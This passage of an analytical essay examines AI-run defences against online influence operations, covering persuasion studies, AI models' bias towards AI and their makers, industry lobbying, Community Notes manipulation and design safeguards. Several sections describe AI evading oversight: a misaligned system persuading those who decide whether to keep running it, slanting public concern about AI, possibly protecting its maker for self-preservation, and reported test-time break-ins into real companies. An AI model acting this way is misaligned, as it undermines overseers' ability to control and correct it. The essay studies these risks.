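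Research on older media suggests the same thing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite decades of work that found newspapers and broadcasters only modestly able to change people's opinions directly, but better able to influence which issues people think about and what they see as the problem. A reader's comment under *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar argument about censorship. The commenter imagines AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor can do the work of hundreds, and thinks this would be very dangerous even without impressive chatbots.

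Small distortions can also grow as people influence each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a population in which each person's opinion is a mixture of where they started and what they see of their contacts' opinions. An AI sits in between and pulls every opinion that people see a little way towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial distortion multiplied by:

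*(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s) × p)*

Here *s* is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion, and *p* is how far the AI pulls. With a pull of 0.1 and a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so an initial distortion of 2 points becomes almost 4. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the same distortion becomes more than 9 points. In simulations on a part of the real Twitter network with about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

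These results come from simulated people, who never leave the platform or become suspicious of it. The study also covers only AI that rewrites or explains posts. A system that ranks or removes posts would also distort people's picture of what others think, but nobody has tested whether the effect would grow in the same way.

Most real experiments with ranking found small changes in political attitudes or none, so the defender's advantage has limits too. None of them hid one subject from everybody, as the scenario requires. Hiding a subject can keep a problem from becoming a public issue, but it is much worse at getting people to adopt a particular new belief.

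A misaligned system might only have to persuade the dozen people who decide whether to keep running it, rather than the public. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes influence over people as a weak link in several other risks, including loss of control over AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the position they heard supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The effect fades within a year, but that helps little if an auditor has to sign a report the next day. Auditors should be harder to persuade than paid volunteers discussing British policy, since they know the subject and can check what the AI tells them. But the weakness of mass persuasion doesn't reduce the risk a company takes when it relies on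 conversations with a model to judge whether the model is safe.

### Rival platforms, offline life and distrust

Competition is probably the best protection. If one platform hides a complaint, people can post it on another, and the difference between the two is evidence of the suppression. Moderation systems disagree widely, so a post that one wrongly removes may survive on another. This protection weakens if several platforms rent the same model or share lists of suspect accounts. It also depends on people using more than one platform, and a complaint that starts in a small community may never reach anyone outside it.

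Life offline protects people best when they can see the facts for themselves. No ranking system can hide brown water from the person who turns on the tap, and neighbours will talk about it. A slant in moderation is harder to see, because someone who loses a post knows about that post but can't tell from it that their region loses 6% of its posts while other regions lose 5%. Somebody has to collect many cases to find such a pattern, and people now mostly do that online.

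There is little sign so far that people are learning to distrust what AI tells them, though they may yet do so. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually have good reasons to trust the AI, unlike a pushy salesman, so what matters is whether they notice when something is off and care enough to look into it. If a defence system is right about thousands of scams and fake accounts, people will trust it a good deal by the time it is wrong about something important.

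General distrust wouldn't help much, since people who doubted everything the platform told them still wouldn't see the posts it had removed. Distrust is more useful in people who can check, such as a reporter who keeps a list of deleted posts or an engineer who reads the raw appeals. In a country with several platforms and a free press, those people would probably expose the fault long before the public fell silent. The danger is much greater where one platform dominates, or where journalists depend on it to find both sources and readers.

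## Influence over what the public believes about AI risk

A platform's AI may both rank posts and answer users' questions. If a popular post argues that this AI has too much power and that the government should restrict it, the AI affects how many people see the argument and what they are told when they ask whether it is true. A judge with a stake in a case would normally step aside, but a platform that relies on AI for this work has few other ways to handle millions of posts about AI.

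Public concern about AI is one source of the rules that restrain it, so a defence system that played down the danger of AI might weaken people's control over the system itself. Playing down the danger of a food additive could make people ill, but it would not weaken that control.

### How worried people are

Most Americans worry about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so this doesn't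 mean 73% expect a catastrophe.

Opinion can also quickly become more favourable to AI. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% by early October. Concern also differs by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious, according to the summary of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

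Much of this concern leads to support for regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact agreed. It also quotes the political scientist Matt Levendusky, who sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces voters it has the right approach. A party would gain less from doing so if voters stopped worrying about AI.

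### A loop between belief and oversight

A small slant in a defence system could therefore weaken the oversight that might have caught it:

1. The system ranks stories about AI accidents slightly lower, and people become a little less worried.
2. Politicians hear from fewer worried voters and drop a plan for independent audits.
3. With fewer rules in the way, companies give the system more work, such as sorting complaints that people used to read.
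4. Journalists and researchers find fewer faults, because there are no audits to read and fewer people inside the company who know about the complaints.
5. The public sees fewer critical reports and worries less, which takes the loop back to step 2.

How far this goes depends on how much of each fall in concern comes back as a further fall. If that share is *k*, and *k* is less than 1:

*total fall = first fall / (1 − k)*

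If each fall in concern causes another *k* times as large, a first fall of 2 points grows to a total of 4 when *k* is 0.5, and 20 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* were 1 or more, concern would keep falling until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured *k*, but it is probably well below 1 today, because people also form their views of AI from their jobs, their electricity bills and the news. Weaker oversight may also cause more accidents, which would slow the fall by making people more worried, but only if they hear about the accidents.

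A counter-influence system could also make the opposite error and exaggerate the threat of manipulation. Such systems exist because people fear manipulation, so exaggerating the threat gives the operator a reason to ask for more data and more powers. With more data the system will flag more accounts, which then seem to justify the request, and this could happen without anyone planning it. The public might accept surveillance it doesn't need, and might later ignore a real warning if it learned that earlier ones were inflated.

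There is already a chatbot built to make people more worried about AI. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, a forum post by its makers, says the chatbot asks for users' age and profession, partly to tailor its answers and partly to learn which arguments work on which groups. The makers say they tried hard to limit it to valid arguments. But one user told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded and should stop, and found that it kept trying to prove all six were loaded. A critic calls it a "lying propaganda bot" in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. One of its makers disputes this and quotes an answer in which the bot acknowledged that most surveys of machine-learning researchers give much lower estimates of the danger.

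Another commenter asked whether the same tool would be even better at persuading people that AI is no great risk. GPT-4o has persuaded people both for and against conspiracy theories, which suggests that it could at least persuade them of this. The tool's makers refused to publish their prompts because others might misuse them.

### Why there is no answer key

A platform can label a false voting date by looking up the correct one, but there is no correct figure to look up for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Waiting may not settle the disagreement either, because nobody would be left to check the estimates if humanity died out, and the absence of a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of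 1% or of 30%.

A platform might ask AI models instead, because they agree much more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. An earlier survey had asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question.

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
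|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |
| Language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' agreement is probably not independent evidence. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers largely repeat what people have written, with some shaping by later training. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones. A fact-checking bot that treated 10% as the accepted figure would report a consensus that the researchers don't have.

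Even narrower claims about AI have moved too fast for a written rule. Suppose a platform had adopted this policy in 2025:

> Label claims about AI incidents that no reliable source has confirmed. Label forecasts that most experts reject. Where experts disagree, follow the government.

The policy would have labelled a post claiming that an AI model broke into a real company's systems during a test, until a developer confirmed such a case. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The right label changed within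 weeks, although nobody had edited the policy. The rule also let the developers, who had the most to lose, decide when the claim became acceptable.

The wording of the post would still matter. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A post claiming that the models had plotted an escape would go beyond the evidence. A label calling the incident a harmless accident would also be wrong, because Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

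The policy would also have labelled a forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers in 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all the update's authors now think this is likely unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. Other experts still expect a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't flatly contradict each other. A model enforcing the rule would have to decide who counts as an expert on which milestone before anyone could know who was right.

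Following the government would not have helped. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). The policy would have meant labelling warnings about extinction as false in September. It would have given no clear answer in November, since someone can accept guardrails without believing that AI could kill everyone. The word "hoax" also combines the claim that the fear is insincere with the claim that it is unjustified. The survey of researchers is good evidence that many people hold the fear sincerely, but it can't show whether the fear is justified.

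A narrower policy would label only claims about past events, not predictions. It would have avoided the mistakes about forecasts and extinction, but would still have depended on companies to admit what happened in their own tests.

### Which way the models lean

Language models tend to favour AI when they give advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for ranked suggestions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Some of this may be good advice, and nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list.

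Their salary test is harder to explain away. The researchers gave the models a job's occupation, location and industry. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in the matched official records paid only 2.7% more.

Some models also treat the company that made them more leniently than other companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. They adjusted for some models being more favourable in general and some scandals being milder. On their measure, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its own maker and entirely unfavourable about every other company.

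| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

In one answer about the discovery that an earlier Grok had looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering, Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour. For all four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may actually be less partial, or they may be better at recognising a test.

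A company's interests can affect its models' forecasts too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, mentioning that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

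A defence system may also have to weigh claims from other AI systems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when given no information about its members, and 17.4% when the majority were fellow AIs in a setting that contrasted AIs with humans. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for AI-written text but show no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, a platform could not remove that preference by using a rival company's model to check the first one.

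A model can recommend a career in AI and defend its maker, yet still put the risk of extinction at 10%. In Kauk's study, the models' median estimate of the risk was twice the researchers' median, and 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

### Can chatbots change views about AI?

Chatbots can shift people's opinions about how chatbots should behave. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, mostly about policy proposals. About half of the proposals addressed questions about chatbots, such as whether they should be predictable and inoffensive by default. Of the people who discussed these proposals, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, although nobody had told the models to persuade them.

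The shifts in people's views tended to go in the same direction as those in a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. This suggests that the models gave people relevant information rather than promoting the models' own interests, though the two processes could have moved people the same way for different reasons. The six models did not differ significantly in their overall effects, so any slant they had was probably shared.

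Using a chatbot doesn't seem to make people relaxed about AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with one. It made them less afraid of the chatbot and of familiar uses of AI such as medicine, but had little effect on their fears about more speculative uses. One brief chat with an old model is weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

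People can also become much more worried in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. The audience was small, had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most researchers. Humans did the persuading, but the result suggests that even people interested enough to attend do not hold their estimates of AI risk very firmly. None of these experiments measured whether ordinary chatbot conversations make people more or less worried about an AI catastrophe.

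### Who pays to shape AI policy

People with a financial interest in AI are openly trying to influence the rules on it. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and prominent executives and investors gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on such spending. Its title uses "influence operation" loosely, since much of this activity is public.

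The largest network, Leading the Future, received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The Intercept found that Leading the Future and another network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

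This spending had mixed results. Bores lost his primary, but thought the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. In November, most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, which shows that the groups spending money on AI policy don't all want the same thing. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of how well the spending worked.

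The companies behind Facebook, YouTube and X all develop advanced AI and run platforms where people argue about it, which gives them a conflict of interest whether or not they act on it. A similar conflict affects the detection of real influence operations. OpenAI, which exposed the Chinese campaign about data centres, needs data centres itself and would benefit if the public came to see all complaints about them as foreign propaganda.

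### What the slants say about motives

The studies show that some models favour AI and that some favour their makers, and the financial interests are on public record. None of the studies shows that an AI system is deliberately calming the public to escape oversight, which is a much larger claim.

Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the favouritism they found, and more than one could be true:

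- *The company wanted it.* Anthropic's published guidance asks Claude to be cautious about causing reputational harm to Anthropic. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the guidance also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users.
- *It was a side effect.* A model trained partly on text by a company's staff may pick up their favourable view of the company.
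- *The model developed the goal itself.* It might protect its maker's reputation as a way of preserving itself or its influence.

Only the last would be an AI's strategy, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Kauk's results are some evidence against a shared strategy, because more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk. A system trying to reassure people would have little reason to do that. However, a strategic system might answer a survey frankly and slant its answers only where they mattered. Researchers could test this by asking a model to assess the same proposed safety rule twice, once as a restriction on itself and once as a restriction on a rival's model.

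Whether a model's slant is deliberate hardly affects the loop between public belief and oversight. A slant picked up from staff emails in the training data could lower public concern just as much as a deliberate one. The difference matters more for the remedy, because retraining is more likely to remove an accidental bias than an aim the model is hiding.

### Would open debate expose a slant?

An optimist can reply that somebody in a free society would notice. Concern about AI has grown since 2021 even as chatbots spread and the industry spent heavily on politics. Researchers found the slants described above and published them. Someone who doubts what Grok says about xAI can ask a rival's model, which isn't biased toward xAI.

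People also resist persuasion better when they know what to look for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which a short warning before the conversation made an AI less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased. However, a similar warning made little difference in the debunking dialogues.

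A warning about a particular slant only helps after someone has found it. On a five-point scale, OpenAI's favouritism score of 0.036 amounts to about 0.14 points, far too little for a user to notice in one answer. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to establish it. Comparing models from different companies works well for this kind of bias, because each company's models favour a different company, but it works badly for a bias they share. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for matched non-AI jobs, so asking a second or third model would usually have confirmed the mistake. The researchers found it by comparing the models' answers with official pay records.

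Critics could show that a platform's AI had hidden reports of an accident, because they could check whether the accident happened. They would find it much harder to show that the AI had made people 5 points too calm about the risk of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has a comparable record of that risk, and critics would first have to agree on how worried people should be. People usually settle such questions through open debate, and much of that debate now takes place on platforms whose owners build AI.

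## Designs that limit a defence system's power

People who disagree about AI risk may still agree on limits to what a platform's AI can do to their posts about it. Researchers and governments have proposed many such limits. Some restrict what a defence system can act on, and others restrict who runs it or how long its decisions last. Nearly all also make the system slower or less effective against real manipulators.

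### Acting on behaviour and origin

The narrowest kind of defence, which Schroeder and colleagues prefer, checks whether accounts are genuine and independent and ignores what they post. It makes capture harder, because an owner can't get a true story deleted just by calling it false. It also avoids the Goodhart problem of rewarding a system for lowering false belief. It does less to prevent accidental slants, since behavioural detectors already flag some communities far more often than others.

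Platforms already act against suspected foreign influence operations. Before the 2026 US midterms, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). France has a government agency, VIGINUM, with a similar remit. An official told The Record that a case must meet four criteria. It must involve a foreign actor and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. The other two criteria concern the manipulation itself, such as the use of artificial means to spread a story.

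VIGINUM does not deal with domestic actors. This keeps it out of French party politics but leaves a large gap in its coverage, since Schroeder and colleagues describe domestic political elites and parties as major drivers of disinformation.

### When a defence may answer back

Schroeder and colleagues would allow AI agents to post counter-messages, but they call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure". In a government's hands, such agents could suppress dissent or promote whoever is in power. The researchers would therefore accept them only under strict, transparent and democratically accountable rules:

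- An independent body oversees the agents.
- The criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign are public, and outsiders can audit them.
- Every defensive message carries a clear watermark and a label that names its source.
- The agents intervene only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

They also want the agents to send a few precise messages rather than many, because flooding a platform would drown out the people the agents are meant to protect. Within these limits, the agents could share accurate information, warn communities targeted by a campaign and teach people how to judge sources.

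The proposal would also let agents "inoculate" communities before a campaign begins. This fits badly with the rest of the proposal because there is nothing to verify yet. A government could use this exception on almost any subject by predicting a campaign about it. Restricting early messages to general lessons about manipulators' tactics would close most of this loophole.

The researchers also explain why defenders shouldn't simply build good swarms to fight malicious ones. Social media tends to reward outrage, fear and group loyalty, so civil and nuanced messages spread less. Honest defenders also can't ethically use the deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation that make malicious swarms effective. A contest between the two kinds of swarm would therefore favour the malicious ones.

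This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Honesty does little to weaken a defence once someone is listening, since a chatbot that researchers told to be accurate still debunked conspiracy theories well. It is a much greater handicap against a fake crowd. If an attacker pretends to be 400 neighbours who all believe a rumour, a labelled defence can expose the false consensus but can't outnumber it, because 400 accounts with the same government label count as one voice.

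France's foreign ministry has tried labelled counter-messages through "French Response", an English-language X account run by people rather than AI agents. The account uses memes and sarcasm against disinformation (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X*). Readers can see who is speaking, but the account doesn't restrict itself to verified manipulation. When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio criticised European culture in January 2026, it replied with a table comparing life expectancy and student debt (Taipei Times, 2026). Rubio was not running a hidden campaign, so the reply was ordinary diplomacy. Going beyond manipulation in this way would matter much more if the ministry had an AI that could argue with millions of people individually.

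### Public criteria and separate operators

Public criteria make capture and misalignment easier to spot, because an overseer can compare decisions with a standard set in advance. But attackers can also use the criteria to learn what to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard, such as "one operator controls these accounts", and show the exact detection thresholds only to auditors.

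The overseer needs limits too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. They suggest enforcing compliance through commercial pressure, such as removing from app stores or advertising markets any platform that breaks the rules. This would take some power from officials but give a lot to the few companies that run those stores and markets.

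Another option is to have separate organisations detect campaigns, enforce rules and persuade people. In the earlier tap water example, a chatbot operator without the detector's list of believers would have to wait for people to come to it. A detection error would also have to get past a second organisation before it affected what people were told about the water.

France separates the investigation of online influence operations from the response to them. The French Foreign Ministry's *Russian Disinformation* (2024) describes VIGINUM as the government's online investigator and a task force of diplomats and military staff as its response team. But VIGINUM belongs to the government's defence and security secretariat, according to its activity report, Viginum (2025), so both bodies answer to the same government. Their separation can catch honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against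 a government that wants to misuse them. It also slows the response, because one team has to convince the other before anyone acts.

### A distributed observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would check evidence across borders.

1. Platforms supply narrowly defined data that protects users' privacy.
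2. Approved researchers analyse it in secure environments.
3. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers add evidence that the platforms don't have or won't share.
4. For severe cross-border cases, an impartial international body evaluates the claims and publishes a verified report.
5. National or regional regulators decide whether to impose penalties.

The observatory could not remove posts or fine anyone, so capturing it would give someone less power than capturing a platform. Anyone who wanted a false verdict would also have to influence several institutions. But its verdicts would still influence readers, who distrust any account that an official-sounding body links to a foreign state. Careful verification might also take weeks, and most campaigns would have done their damage by then.

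Parts of such a network exist. The Counter Disinformation Network coordinated research on one Russia-aligned operation on X in six languages, including a French chapter co-written by Roussel, *Fool me once*. The European Digital Media Observatory has fifteen hubs, one of which, DE FACTO, published *We must break the rules of prudence*. In February 2025 VIGINUM's head suggested a European centre to coordinate states' efforts, according to Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European 'centre of excellence'*. A centre run by states would probably be faster than the observatory, but less independent of governments.

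### Competing providers and feeds that users choose

If users could choose who ranks and labels their posts, a captured provider could mislead only its own customers, and comparison with its rivals might expose it. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds and labelling services that outsiders build. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The optional "AI shields" that Schroeder and colleagues propose could calculate their scores locally, which would protect users' privacy.

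A defence that people can switch off won't protect those who do, and they may be the people manipulators reach most easily. Giving users a choice may also change little in practice. If 95% of them keep the default feed, whoever controls the default still controls what most people see.

Community Notes shows how an open market can end up with one dominant supplier. Anyone can apply to run an AI note writer by submitting 50 test notes that pass automatic checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts had begun this process by June 2026, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active. Yet X's own system wrote most of the notes on display. Even a more balanced market would not remove errors that the competing models share.

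### What openness costs Community Notes

X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Outsiders can rerun the algorithm to check that X displayed the right notes, which makes quiet interference by the owner much harder. They can also look for Goodhart failures, such as AI writers that avoid divisive subjects. Li and Bakker were able to test their AI note writer on real users because this data was available.

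Attackers can use the same data. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group could fake agreement between political opponents. The group's accounts first rate old notes so that the algorithm places some accounts on the left and others on the right. Then they all rate the target note as helpful. In a simulation, 100 accounts spread across most of the political range after rating 100 notes each.

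The partisan note in the earlier example had a helpfulness of 0.20, because eight right-leaning raters liked it and two left-leaning raters didn't. If two fake left-leaning accounts also mark it helpful, the average rating on the left rises from 0 to 0.5 and the note's helpfulness rises to 0.45, above the threshold of 0.40. This calculation ignores the algorithm's penalty for notes with few ratings. With real data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings could push as many as 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold. They tested only the core formula, and X has other protections against coordinated rating.

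A similar attack can hide good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated raters who always marked down notes they thought helpful. When these made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm stopped displaying any helpful notes. The researchers tested X's algorithm because neither Meta nor TikTok, which run similar programmes, gave them access to data or code.

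Openness still seems worth the risk here. X has deployed fixes for the attack that Selvam and colleagues found, although several of those researchers work for X and might have found it anyway. A closed system also gives honest outsiders little chance to warn anyone about flaws, and a determined attacker can still probe it by trial and error. The 48-hour delay in publishing ratings is a sensible compromise, because attackers have to guess the latest ratings but researchers can still check them later.

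Human raters limit what the AI can do, but their time is scarce. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns that notes could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and that AI writers could overwhelm raters. A platform could therefore keep its promise to let people decide, yet give them more notes than they can read carefully.

### Human appeals

Neumann and colleagues argue that language models can't take responsibility for their decisions, so they should only assist people, and users should be able to contest the outcome. A platform that applied this strictly would need many reviewers. If it removes a million posts a day and a person spends one minute on each, it needs about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. If people review only appeals, it needs about 210, assuming users appeal 2% of removals and each appeal takes five minutes.

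The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. It also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, though that body's rulings don't bind the platform. Appeals mainly protect against a model's mistakes and against attackers who file false reports. They offer less protection against a captured owner, who may also control the reviewers.

People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account as part of a coordinated campaign. Reviewers should also check some decisions that nobody appealed, because some communities rarely complain. The main drawback of prompt disclosure is that it warns people who really are running a campaign that the platform has found them.

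### Expiry dates for emergency powers

During an election or a riot, a platform might demote all posts on a subject until it can check them. An expiry date would end this power automatically unless an independent body publicly renewed it. A captured operator would have to keep asking for permission, and engineers would have to re-examine forgotten rules. But an attacker could wait for the power to lapse.

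Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 US election were temporary. The whistleblower Frances Haugen later said the company had turned them off too soon, before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, while Facebook said it had kept some in place. Governments often keep temporary powers for too long. An expiry date helps only if the people who can renew the power are willing to let it end. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

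### Outside measurement of beliefs

A platform that measures its own success can choose easy questions or drive away the users who give the wrong answers. An outside survey would avoid both problems if it followed the same people after they left the platform. It would help most against Goodhart failures, and might also reveal a slant that nobody intended. It wouldn't weaken the defence much, but it would be slow and imprecise. With 2,000 people in each of two surveys, a change of less than about 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

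Schroeder and colleagues want governments and technology firms to fund such independent measurement. The studies of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election came fairly close to this, since outside academics designed them with Meta. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". A survey organisation with its own participants would not need a platform's permission, but it would have to protect its records carefully, because a list of what named people believe would be useful to any manipulator.

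### Proof that an account is human

If each person could run only a few accounts, swarms would be much more expensive and platforms would have less reason to monitor everyone. Platforms could enforce such a limit by demanding identity documents, but a government or hacker could then find out who wrote what. South Korea made large websites verify users' identities from 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites there, and a year later the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

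Schroeder and colleagues suggest "verified-yet-anonymous" posting instead. A blind signature is one way to do this. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already registered, then signs a digital token without seeing its contents. The platform can confirm the signature but doesn't learn the person's name, and the issuer can't tell which account used the token.

This protects dissidents far better than a real-name rule, but the researchers say it is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identification, fingerprint or iris scans create privacy risks of their own, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. People can also rent out their tokens. At $10 each, 5,000 accounts would cost an operator $50,000, which would deter a prankster but not a state. The researchers would therefore require people to verify themselves again periodically. Even then, a token proves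 only that a person owns the account, and that person may let an AI write every post.

### Two days before an election

Attackers have good reason to act late in a campaign, when there is little time to respond. Bond (2026) reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups increase their efforts in the last weeks before the 2026 US midterms. Secrecy and speed are most useful at this stage, both to defenders and to anyone who wants to abuse the defence.

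Suppose a country votes on Sunday. On Friday a detector flags 400 accounts spreading a story that the leading candidate took a bribe. Nobody yet knows whether one operator runs the accounts or whether the story is true.

Under a centralised design, one company's AI removes the flagged accounts and the story within minutes, and its chatbot tells anyone who asks that the story is false. Under a restricted design, the platform may at first only stop recommending the flagged accounts' posts, and it must announce the restriction and tell the account holders. The restriction expires after six hours unless a separate organisation confirms that one operator runs the accounts. If the organisation confirms this, the platform removes the accounts and labels the story, but real users can keep discussing it.

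| What is happening | Centralised design | Restricted design |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, false story | Stops almost all of it | Removes the accounts, but the story survives |
| One operator, true story | Hides the truth from voters | Removes the accounts and leaves the story up |
| Real people, false story | Stops the story by silencing voters | Slows the story for six hours |
| Real people, true story | Silences voters and hides the truth | Slows the story for six hours |

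The choice depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose the story would get 50,000 views an hour, or 2.4 million by Sunday morning, and the restricted measures halve its views while they last. If the accounts are fake, the restricted design lets through 1.2 million views that the centralised one would have stopped. If they are real, they lose all 2.4 million views under the centralised design and 150,000 under the restricted one, a difference of 2.25 million.

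Let *q* be the chance that the flag is wrong. If a lost genuine view does as much harm as a manipulated one, the centralised design does better when:

*(1 − q) × 1.2 million > q × 2.25 million*

This holds when *q* is below about 35%. In the earlier base-rate example, about half of the flagged accounts were real, so the restricted design would do better. The centralised design would do much better with a detector that is wrong 1% of the time. An honest operator with an excellent detector therefore has a good argument for speed.

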